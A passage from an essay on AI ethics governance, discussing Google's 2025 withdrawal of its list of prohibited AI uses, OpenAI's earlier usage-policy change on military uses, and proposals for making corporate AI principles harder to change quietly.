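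On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version without the list. In a blog post the same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They didn't mention that the list was gone. The new version still refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which would rule out some weapons but not all. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but kept a ban on developing weapons.

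The episode is awkward for Munn as well as for Google, which would have had little reason to remove the 2018 list if it had been meaningless. Reporters noticed the change within hours because the list was specific, and they would have had nothing to report if Google had only promised to be "socially beneficial". But being specific did not make the list harder to withdraw. Google wrote, interpreted and deleted it without any of the outside oversight that Wagner had asked for.

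It therefore also matters who can change a company's principles and whether the company has to announce the change. The EU guidelines are harder to change because the group that wrote them no longer exists, and UNESCO's members would have to amend the Recommendation at a General Conference. Governments can still ignore either text. A company could give its principles some of the same protection by promising to publish any change, with reasons, several months before it takes effect. Its employees would then have time to object, as Google's did in 2018.
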